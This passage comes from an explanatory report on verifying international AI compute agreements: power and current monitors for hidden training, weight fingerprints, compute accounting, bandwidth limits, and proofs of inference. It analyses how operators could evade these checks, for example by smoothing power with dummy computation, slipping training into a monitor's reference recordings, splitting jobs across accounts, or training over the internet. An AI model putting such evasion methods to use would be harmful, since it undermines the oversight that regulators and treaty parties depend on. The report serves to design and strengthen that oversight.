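The search also covers only training in which the chips work in step. An operator could use a rhythm outside the search range or let the chips work independently, though either may make training less efficient. The verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms, but would need longer frames.

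### Smoothing the power for honest reasons

A battery or similar energy store between the chips and the meter could remove the rhythm from the meter's readings without slowing training, by charging when power draw is low in each step and discharging when it is high. The operator would have to buy and maintain the equipment and would lose some energy in every cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham did not simulate this, and it is probably the biggest gap in their argument that hiding is expensive.

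Operators have a good reason to install such equipment anyway, since large power swings can damage the grid. In May 2026, the body responsible for the North American grid's reliability named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause harmful oscillations, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a US utility, limits a data centre's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, a range that includes every frequency the tracker searches. A 100-megawatt training job whose power dropped by 30% in each step would probably break the limit unless the operator smoothed the job's power draw.

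*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-kilowatt prototype that uses filters and stored energy to smooth a rack's power draw. A verifier could deal with such equipment by putting the meter between it and the chips, or by measuring the power flowing into and out of the energy store, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

Smoothing on the chips themselves is harder to get around, because moving the meter closer would not recover the pulses in power that training produces. Ardestani and colleagues describe software that keeps Meta's chips busy with useless calculations whenever training would let their power drop. On a very large training cluster, it removed the visible pulses and slowed the work by less than 3%. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a similar disguise and the tracker still detected every run, but nobody has published a test of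 the tracker on Meta's smoothed power. If Meta's software hides training from the tracker as well as it smooths power for the grid, hiding from a facility meter could require far less than 93% more compute.

A treaty that relied on facility meters would therefore need rules on smoothing. It could require operators to declare smoothing and to let inspectors turn it off for short tests if the grid could tolerate the swings in power. Fast probes might also help, since the optimiser update could still have a recognisable pattern when total power is steady, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this.

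### Learning only what is permitted

Both methods so far depend on knowing what training looks like. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson instead tried recording only the work the operator has declared and flagging anything that looks different. The verifier can build this monitor without examples of disguised training. The operator also has a harder task, because hidden work has to resemble the declared work, not just avoid resembling training.

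Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, using a coil like Gargiulo and Kulp's but taking only about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. The monitor uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the recordings at random. Unusual recordings take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they get higher scores. The monitor scores five-second windows of current that start one second apart, and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive scores exceed a threshold.

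On the test day, the chip ran 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, between periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically after three seconds. In separate recordings of five kinds of disguise, it flagged at least 99.9% of the training. None of these disguises had been adapted to this monitor, and they did not include diluted LoRA.

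The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent less than half an hour writing answers and no time reading prompts. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was writing answers, but with so little data, the true false alarm rate during that work could be as high as 6.3 an hour. A verifier with thousands of chips would need a much better estimate.

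The method depends on the reference, the recordings of permitted work. The monitor learns what is normal from one part of these recordings, and another sets the alarm threshold. Kimpson found that mistakes in the reference can cause two very different failures.

If declared work is missing from both parts, the monitor raises alarms constantly. When Kimpson left out idling and prompt reading, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A monitor that does this is useless, but the verifier will notice the problem.

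If the recordings that set the threshold include something the monitor has not learned, the threshold rises and the monitor stops raising alarms. Setting the threshold with idle recordings made it miss all 188 episodes and raise no alarms on declared work. Training has the same effect if an operator manages to run it during the recording. Adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings reduced detection of the hardest disguise to zero.

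The verifier can test for this by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so this test would have exposed it. But after the 90 seconds of added training, the monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed disguised training, so it would have passed a test that used only ordinary training. The known training therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as disguised training would.

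Inspectors would also have to supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. In a rough check, a reference recorded in a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A company that serves many models would have to record each type of work, and nobody has measured how long that would take.

### Comparing the three studies

| Study | Sensor | Setting | Result | Main limits |
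|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026 | Current probe, 10 million readings a second | One real H200, 17 models | 97% accuracy; at least 98% detection of four disguises with the extra check | Single chip; no recordings of a model writing answers |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026 | Facility power meter, at least 2 readings a second | Simulation | At least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes; 87% of the best-hidden runs in a day | No measured facility; energy storage not simulated |
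| Kimpson, November 2026 | Current probe, 200,000 readings a second | One real H200, one model with 168 million parameters | All 188 hidden episodes; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Single chip; mostly idle during the false-alarm test; a bad reference can blind it |

The probe results are measurements of single chips. The facility results are simulated, except for the overheads, which were measured on one A100. None of the three studies measured a cluster.

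Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on another set of recordings. The version trained on ordinary jobs wrongly flagged 2.4% of prompt reading as training, but missed all of one run in which training and inference shared the chip. The version also trained on disguised jobs caught that run, but flagged all of the prompt reading as training. The two sets of recordings differed in sampling rate and filtering, which may explain some of these errors. Even so, a verifier could not have known in advance which mistake to expect, so verifiers should test any classifier on a site's permitted work before relying on it.

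### What an alarm proves

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor proves at most that the chip did something its operator had not declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI work, and the size of its score did not distinguish this work from training.

An alarm from the facility tracker means that the power has a steady rhythm like that of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five loads that have such a rhythm but do not train a model:

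- a job that goes through all the steps of training and then discards the result
- a job that calculates how the weights should change but never changes them
- a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle
- a power controller that keeps switching between two levels
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts

They gave the verifier three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's score alone. Each classifier labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time. No classifier can solve this completely, because two jobs that produce the same power readings will always get the same result. Faster readings would not expose the first job, since it includes a real optimiser update.

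The practical problem is honest work that looks like training, since an operator with something to hide has little reason to run a job that only imitates it. A company that tests a model on a large batch of questions, or uses separate servers to read prompts, may produce a regular rhythm. The A100 that the researchers measured also had its own rhythm at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, caused by its power management. This rhythm should be relatively weaker in a large cluster because the chips' controllers do not work in step.

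A verifier could list each facility's known rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. But an operator who knew the list could hide training by running it at one of the ignored frequencies.

The alarm also doesn't show whether the training is forbidden, since permitted fine-tuning and small training runs have a rhythm too. Total energy is a poor measure of how much computing took place, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated that, on A100 chips, a power meter alone might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format. With the strictest extra conditions, including the ability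 to rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions but does not by itself establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its plans. Inspectors would then have to find out what the job actually computed.

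## Checking how a declared job used its compute

When an operator declares that a job is training, the overseer must still check whether the job followed the rules. Some rules may limit total compute. Shavit lists others that a verifier could enforce by examining the training itself, such as limits on the kind of data, the share of steps that use RL, or how well the finished model does in agreed tests. The overseer can't check these other limits from power readings. It could check them from the operator's code, data and weights, but the operator has strong reasons to keep those secret. Most proposals therefore try to test the operator's account without requiring the operator to hand them over.

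In Shavit's 2023 design, chips record fingerprints of the weights they hold, the operator keeps a training record that must match those fingerprints, and governments track who owns the chips.

### Fingerprints of the weights

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training job holds a piece of it, called a shard, with millions or billions of weights that change at every step. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip, copies the shard to the operator's own storage and computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, and in practice no other file will have the same hash.

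The verifier receives only the hash. If an inspector later asks for the shard, the operator has to produce the original, because any substitute would have a different hash. Snapshots have to be taken at random times, since an operator who could predict them could load harmless weights just beforehand. They also have to be rare, because pausing one chip can delay all the others in the job. Shavit's calculations assume each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average.

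The scheme fails if the operator can replace the firmware, so the chip must run only firmware signed by its maker. Many older chips lack the security features for this. Even on newer ones, an operator with unlimited physical access can probably defeat the protection, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would find.

For existing chips, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an alternative that puts a second, secure processor next to the AI chip. Both sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The second processor could record the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. The two researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think engineers could probably design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to chips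 already in use.

Another difficulty is that AI chips also do non-AI work, such as climate modelling. In 2023, Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to recognise training, so would have exempted some chips from recording. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the operator allowed the verifier to monitor. The workload classifiers of 2026 could narrow this gap, although they make the errors and can be fooled by the disguises already described.

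### Testing the training record

An inspector can learn little from a shard without knowing the rest of the model or where it came from. The operator therefore has to keep a training transcript containing the settings, the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices), the training data in the order they were used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals.

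To test the transcript, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and repeats the recorded training between them. The result should be close to the later checkpoint:

distance between recorded and recomputed weights < tolerance

The verifier has to allow for small differences in results because chips do not repeat long calculations exactly. If the transcript passes and the weights in it contain the shard that the chip recorded, the verifier has good evidence of which data and settings produced the model.

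Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the run itself, so the verifier repeats a random sample of segments:

chance of finding a false segment = 1 − (1 − share of segments that are false)^number of checks

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks find at least one about 95% of the time. This probability hardly depends on the length of the run. In a run with 100,000 segments, 300 checks use 0.3% of the original compute, while in a run with 1,000 segments they use 30%. Shorter segments therefore take less compute to check, but each one needs a stored checkpoint. At one terabyte per checkpoint, 100,000 of them would fill 100 petabytes.

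Sampling is much weaker against a small amount of cheating. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance of catching one. The formula also assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it. If a check exposes it only half the time and 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks succeed 78% of the time, and the verifier needs about 600 to reach 95%.

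That assumption is the least secure part of the design. Researchers first developed this kind of test to prove who owned a model, and others then constructed false transcripts that passed it. Shavit's version must withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a convincing fake than on the original training. The paper defines what a secure test must achieve but leaves finding one to later work.

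Some rules would make faking harder. The operator could have to start every run from random weights generated by an agreed method, which would prevent it from reporting one long run as several short ones. It could also have to submit a hash of its data and settings before training begins. Because it would not yet know when the chips will record their weights or what those weights will be, it could not invent a false account to match them. Shavit points out that the hash requirement does not easily extend to RL, where the training material does not exist in advance, and this limitation matters more now than it did in 2023.

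Someone must also handle the secret data for the test. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The operator would load its transcript there, and the cluster would report only whether the transcript matched its hashes, passed the tests and followed the rules. Rival states would struggle to build one, because each would suspect the other of tampering with the hardware. Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computers would be hard to achieve.

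### Choosing which chips to inspect

Even a perfect record of the declared chips would miss training that the operator runs on other chips, so Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Monitors would count the silicon wafers as they left each plant, and whoever last held a wafer or chip would be responsible if it went missing. A directory similar to the chip registry described earlier would list the owner of every finished chip.

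Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random and either visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number against the directory, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. One chip with a hash from a forbidden run is enough to expose that run.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, and inspectors want to detect a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. To finish in 30 days at full speed, the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the company's chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one during those 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence of the run, and 63 inspections a month give a 90% chance of finding evidence.

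Shavit calculated the number of inspections per year for several sizes of run, with the same 90% target:

| Size of run | Owner with 100,000 chips | World total of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (PaLM, a 2022 Google model) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs use more chips, so inspectors can find them with fewer samples. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped the run at that point. With these numbers, inspectors can therefore be sure of detecting a run only if it is at least twice the stated size. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations has to design the sampling for half the limit and inspect about twice as many chips.

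Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The plan looks manageable at that size, but the number of inspectors needed grows as more chips are sold, chips get faster and training becomes more efficient.

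### Accounting for the chip-hours

A verifier could look for a forbidden run by inspecting random chips. Alternatively, the operator could try to show that it didn't have enough spare compute for one, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, the verifier confirms as many of the entries as possible, and the two then work out whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would have been enough for a large run.

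The cluster in the earlier examples has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at least 2.8 million chip-hours. The cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the operator has to account for more than 61% of them to rule out such a run within that month. But a hidden run could be spread over a year, and the cluster has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. To rule out a run over that period, the operator has to account for about 97% of them. An operator with 100,000 of these chips would have to account for about 99.7% of its chip-hours.

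Small gaps add up, and a monitor that is right 95% of the time may leave more than enough room for undeclared work. Several operators could also pool their unexplained compute time, so the verifier has to total the gaps across companies. Scher and Thiergart worry that progress in distributed training, which spreads one job over many sites, could make even groups of about 5,000 chips worth monitoring.

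The verifier can confirm entries by rerunning samples, as in Shavit's design, or by using a classifier. Rerunning gives the best evidence but requires access to code, and Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures governments would guard AI code as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Idle chips are easier to check, since a chip without power cannot train anything.

The study for the Joint Research Centre by Erben and colleagues considers the same problem from a domestic regulator's perspective. It separates checking the declared amount of compute from checking for undeclared runs. The regulator can check the declared amount by comparing the two counts described earlier, and monitoring large clusters can reveal undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, who could help with either problem. An engineer who worked on an undeclared run knows details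 that metering can't capture, and a company under EU law would find it harder to silence its staff than a state would.

### Reporting how a company divides its compute

In November 2026, two proposals applied this kind of accounting to AI companies as a way of slowing, or "pacing", development. Both rely on verified compute allocation disclosures, the regular audited reports described earlier. Lifland would have the auditors confirm that the company divided the compute they can see as it claimed, and that it uses no compute they cannot see.

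Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development short of switching off the chips needs both checks, even a rule that makes companies wait before using a new model internally. The disclosures would also let a regulator limit research, not just training runs. If a rule delays only the runs, companies can keep improving their methods in the meantime and then advance suddenly when they are allowed to train.

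Dean and Larsen, whose log of jobs and GPU-hours appeared earlier, give the more detailed version. For each research job, the company would also record which agent started it and which other jobs and AI agents it started. For a model serving customers, the company would record whether the conversations are used in training. It would keep transcripts except where it has promised customers not to retain their data.

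The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sort the jobs with a mixture of AI and human review. Any job that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps with safety. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle. In a hypothetical example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to safety classifiers, and 4% to other research. Another 2% serves customers whose conversations also become training data, and the remaining 7% is idle.

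A new report would come out about every two weeks. It would include the estimated error, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research. The company would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in that category really belonged to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If the share were 1%, the chance would be 26%. The auditor would also have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

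Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports where a false statement has legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures later. Executives could still lie, and staff could mislead executives. Dean and Larsen are most concerned that a company could defeat the report without an explicit lie, by using compute from outside the company or by classifying capabilities work as something else. They would require companies to state explicitly that they do neither.

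Dean and Larsen think the basic method would fail against a company under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that adding more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6% even in that case. The 6% figure is an estimate for a scheme that has not been built, and they say in the accompanying post that they are not very confident in any given detail.

How much a 6% error matters depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that this limit, if it began in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. If the error is six percentage points, a company could actually be using 21%. That is a serious violation, but it is far below the 64% used for capabilities research in the example without pacing, so the limit would still have most of its effect.

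The same 6% error would be much too large to rule out a single hidden run. For a company with 100,000 chips of the speed used above, 6% of a year's chip-hours is 53 million. At 40% utilisation, those chip-hours would be enough for a run of about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than seven times the EU's threshold. Disclosures with this much error suit a limit on the overall pace of research much better than a ban on training above a fixed size.

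### Limiting links and wiping memory

A verifier could make large training runs impractical by limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips, without having to work out what the chips did. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge updates to its weights, while a chatbot mostly sends and receives text, which takes up very little space. The limit would therefore slow training far more than inference.

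Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into pods of about 128. Links inside a pod would stay fast, but links to anything outside it would be too slow for training. If each pod were allowed to send ten megabytes a second, a full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. The same link could carry 2.5 million tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token.

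Inspectors could enforce a bandwidth limit with specialised networking equipment, visits and cameras, without seeing any code or requiring new chips. Scher and Thiergart think it may be one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon. But they note that a limit designed around text would obstruct permitted image and video models, which need much faster links. They also warn that developers may find ways to train with far less communication, which would force inspectors to tighten the limit and hinder honest users.

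Periodic wiping would make the limit harder to get around. Training builds up results over weeks, so a verifier could order the memory erased at short intervals and let the operator reload only approved models. A hidden run would then lose its progress at each wipe unless the operator had already sent it out through the slow link. To confirm that the memory is empty, the verifier can fill it with random data and ask for the data back, as in the memory test described earlier. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for inspections between rival states, includes wiping as one of several defences.

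Wiping is still too slow in practice. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's aim of making claims provable, such as that certain chips are doing only inference. In an initial test, Amodo took about 24 hours to provably wipe a single rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. At that speed, wiping a rack once a week would take up a seventh of its working time. Keeping storage drives outside the racks might remove much of the problem, since the chips' own memory is far smaller.

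*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers slower links, wiping and recomputation, among other measures, for an emergency. Its author looked into them for about a week and knew of no prototype that reached the required performance, so it is still unclear whether governments could set up such checks quickly.

### Recomputing what a model wrote

Checking inference is simpler than checking training because each answer is a small, separate computation, whereas a segment of training depends on everything before it. The verifier needs an approved model, the input text and the output text, and can then rerun the model on the input and compare the result with the original output.

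In the draft design for rival states, devices called network taps would copy all the data entering and leaving the operator's servers and give the verifier only signed hashes of it. The operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier would choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to bring the matching data into a sealed room, where computers would check it and release only the answer to an agreed question.

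Each side suspects the other's chips, so the design doesn't require a computer that both trust. Several simple devices from different suppliers would each do the same security-critical work, and both sides would compare the results. Nobody has built the system yet, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a target for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

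The draft aims to do more than detect large training runs. A verifier cannot tell from total FLOP, or from the split between training and inference, whether an operator used an approved model for a forbidden purpose such as fraud. To check that, the verifier needs evidence of individual requests, which makes the scheme much more intrusive than a power meter.

Recomputing an answer does not always reproduce it exactly. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result on a GPU, and a small difference may change the next token. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* discusses prototypes in which recomputation fails to match about 1% of the time even when the operator is honest. The post concludes that an operator could take 1% of its answers from an undeclared model without arousing suspicion.

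A commenter replied that the 1% applies to tokens, not to whole answers. In an honest answer of 1,000 tokens, about ten would differ, while an answer from another model would differ in many more and stand out. The verifier can also measure how unlikely each mismatched token was under the approved model, which limits what a cheat could gain by changing a few tokens in every answer. This seems right and makes recomputation considerably stronger than one would expect from the 1% figure, though a small allowance for error remains.

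### Cryptographic proofs

Recomputation requires someone to run the model again with its weights and the customer's text. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a file that lets a verifier confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them, and can then prove that a particular answer came from those weights.

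For years the method was far too slow. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered such proofs infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. That November, Anthropic presented FlashProve, a prototype it built with university researchers and the company StarkWare, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. Anthropic mentions checks on limits to AI development as one possible use, alongside consumer products and internal security.

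*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests of FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The provider needs about 39 minutes to prepare its commitment, which then serves for roughly 16 million requests.

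Proving an answer took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it with standard software, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. No provider could do that for every answer, but a verifier needs proofs for only some of them. If the provider can make proofs afterwards from saved records, proving a random one in 1,000 answers would add about 7% to its computing.

Suppose a provider gives a million answers a day, each 1,024 tokens long including the prompt, and proves 1,000 that the verifier chooses. One H100 could produce the proofs in about 2.6 hours. If 0.3% of the answers came from the wrong model, the verifier would have a 95% chance of detecting this within a day. The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones it has to prove.

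A proof's reliability depends on the software that makes and checks it. The FlashProve team proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that its method does not accept false statements within the terms of the theorem. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the system's paper, Lean version and working code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

A more basic limit is that each proof covers only one answer. It shows that the approved model wrote that answer, but not what the chip did for the rest of the day, so a provider could prove every answer honestly and train another model overnight. To rule that out, the verifier needs compute accounting, restricted links or memory wipes. FlashProve's proofs also do not cover training. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that research groups at the May 2026 workshop discussed proofs of how much compute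 a training run used, but it lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

### Inference only, or training too?

Some researchers want to start with verifying inference because it is easier to check than training. Inference-only verification would confirm that monitored chips run only permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training. Training verification would let training continue within limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, uses these definitions and sees growing interest in the inference-only approach. AI 2040, the project behind the Plan A agreement mentioned earlier, proposes starting with inference and adding training later.

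Lui warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only tools, but does not call them useless. Lui accepts that checking training is arguably harder and does not ask researchers to tackle it directly.

The main reason to start with inference is that checks on it could be ready sooner. The approved models form a fixed list, so the verifier can apply one simple test to every answer. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proof of which model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers want such proof so they can detect insiders who tamper with their models, so companies may pay for part of the work before any treaty exists.

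But the simple test works only if the monitored chips do no training. Governments would have to agree to stop all training, which would also prevent developers from retraining a model to correct dangerous behaviour. If governments later wanted to permit some training, they would need tools that researchers had neglected. Governments may find it harder to sign and keep a treaty that can only stop training or leave it unmonitored.

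RL also blurs the boundary between training and inference, since a model makes its attempts through inference. Every attempt would pass recomputation, even if someone then used the attempts to train a model on unmonitored chips. An inference-only scheme therefore also has to control where the output goes. Dean and Larsen's record of what feeds into training would help with this. Starting with inference makes sense if governments may need a pause soon, provided that work on training records continues meanwhile.

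### Inspectors instead of instruments

Most of these tools are unfinished, but some researchers say an agreement doesn't have to wait for them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and compute readings, using monitoring systems that the companies already operate.

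Letting inspectors read the code and question the engineers avoids the hardest technical problems, because they do not have to infer training from a power reading or prove anything cryptographically. But it also gives a rival state a close look at the methods that most of the technical proposals try to protect. Scher and Thiergart agree that more access can often replace technology, and they expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Whether governments would let foreign inspectors read their most valuable code is a political question, and fear of losing an AI race makes them less likely to agree.

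*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, takes a position between the two. It finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative technological advances. Existing hardware is enough for some agreements, while others need major investment in equipment and installation.

Even a scheme that relied mainly on instruments would need people to interpret its failures. A hash may fail to match because the operator cheated, a stray particle changed one bit in memory, or the checking software made a mistake. False alarms could destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but a cheat can blame a malfunction if the verifier accepts every excuse. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends extensive testing to learn which errors are normal.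 Both sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures, to continue until they could tell an accident from a deliberate breach.

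## Which people and states could stay out of sight

Checks on declared jobs work only on chips that the overseer knows about. Someone can avoid them by splitting a job into parts too small to report, or by running it on hidden chips. The difficulty depends mostly on how much compute the job needs. A state needs thousands of chips and the electricity to run them to train a leading model in secret, while somebody adapting a finished model may need one chip for an afternoon.

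### Cloud customers who split a job

Compute structuring is splitting or altering a job so that no part of it meets a reporting rule. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare it to the splitting of bank payments described earlier. A developer could train a model in stages on different accounts, or run parts of the job side by side at several providers. It could also disguise the job as something other than training. Seferis and Fist argue that providers could detect all of this under five assumptions:

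- Fewer than ten providers can supply enough chips for a frontier training run.
- They record the size, speed and network traffic of each job.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a regulator.
- The developer is in a hurry and wants to finish within about 18 months.

The last assumption is that oversight does not have to make secret training impossible. Seferis and Fist would count it as safe if a developer could escape notice only by taking three years or more, because the leading models would have advanced by then. With the chips in the earlier examples, at 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 5,300 chips for 18 months or 2,600 for three years.

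The provider first compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between computers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potentially training. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, or the parts of a split job would fall below it. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

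The overseer then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran simultaneously and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed is above the limit, someone inspects the customer. For example, 20 consecutive jobs of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP are each far below 10²⁶, but they total 1.2 × 10²⁶.

Rahman and Tajdari warn that this defence fails if customers can pass training off as other work. Seferis and Fist reply, in effect, that disguising a job can add activity but cannot reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. Their size limits would therefore still flag a disguised job that a workload classifier had missed. The limits would also cause many false alarms. If operations are counted at peak speed, 1,000 of these chips reach 10²⁴ in under 12 days whatever they are doing, so a company using them only to serve a chatbot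 would soon be flagged. Seferis and Fist consider this acceptable because they expect few companies to be involved.

The paper is a reasoned argument with no experiments, so it gives no detection rates. Splitting a job into consecutive stages takes little extra effort because the technical work hardly changes. The defence against it depends almost entirely on record-keeping, and providers do not yet share the necessary reports. The method also adds up jobs by customer, so it fails if nobody notices that two companies have the same owner, and the Megaspeed case suggests that this is easy to miss. The method is weaker still for the EU's threshold, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 18 months needs only about 530 chips, which many more than ten providers could probably supply.

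Seferis and Fist say their method would miss one kind of training, in which the separate parts exchange almost no data. This could happen if developers learned to train parts of a large model independently and combine them at the end. They doubted that such methods would work at the frontier, because the experiments they cited used only four servers with eight chips each. Researchers have since taken these methods considerably further.

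### Training over the internet

In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the researchers who introduced it found that sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

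In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what appears to be the largest completed run of this kind. They trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join, but each participant was expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) puts the number of participants at about 20, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) puts it at more than 70. Participants came and went, so the smaller figure may be the number at any one time.

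The sites training Covenant-72B combined their changes every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, so each site sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had shared a full update after every step. One compressed update is only about two gigabytes, which would not stand out at a cloud provider. Seferis and Fist expected frontier training to produce detectable traffic even after reductions of a thousandfold or more, and they may still be right for much larger models.

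By the formula given earlier, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-5 below is Epoch AI's, as cited by Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

| Model or threshold | Training compute | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 times |
| Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 80 times |
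| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 140 times |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | 210 times |

Covenant-72B is about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2. Participants with weaker hardware have trained much smaller models. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 computers, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. That run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, an eighteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

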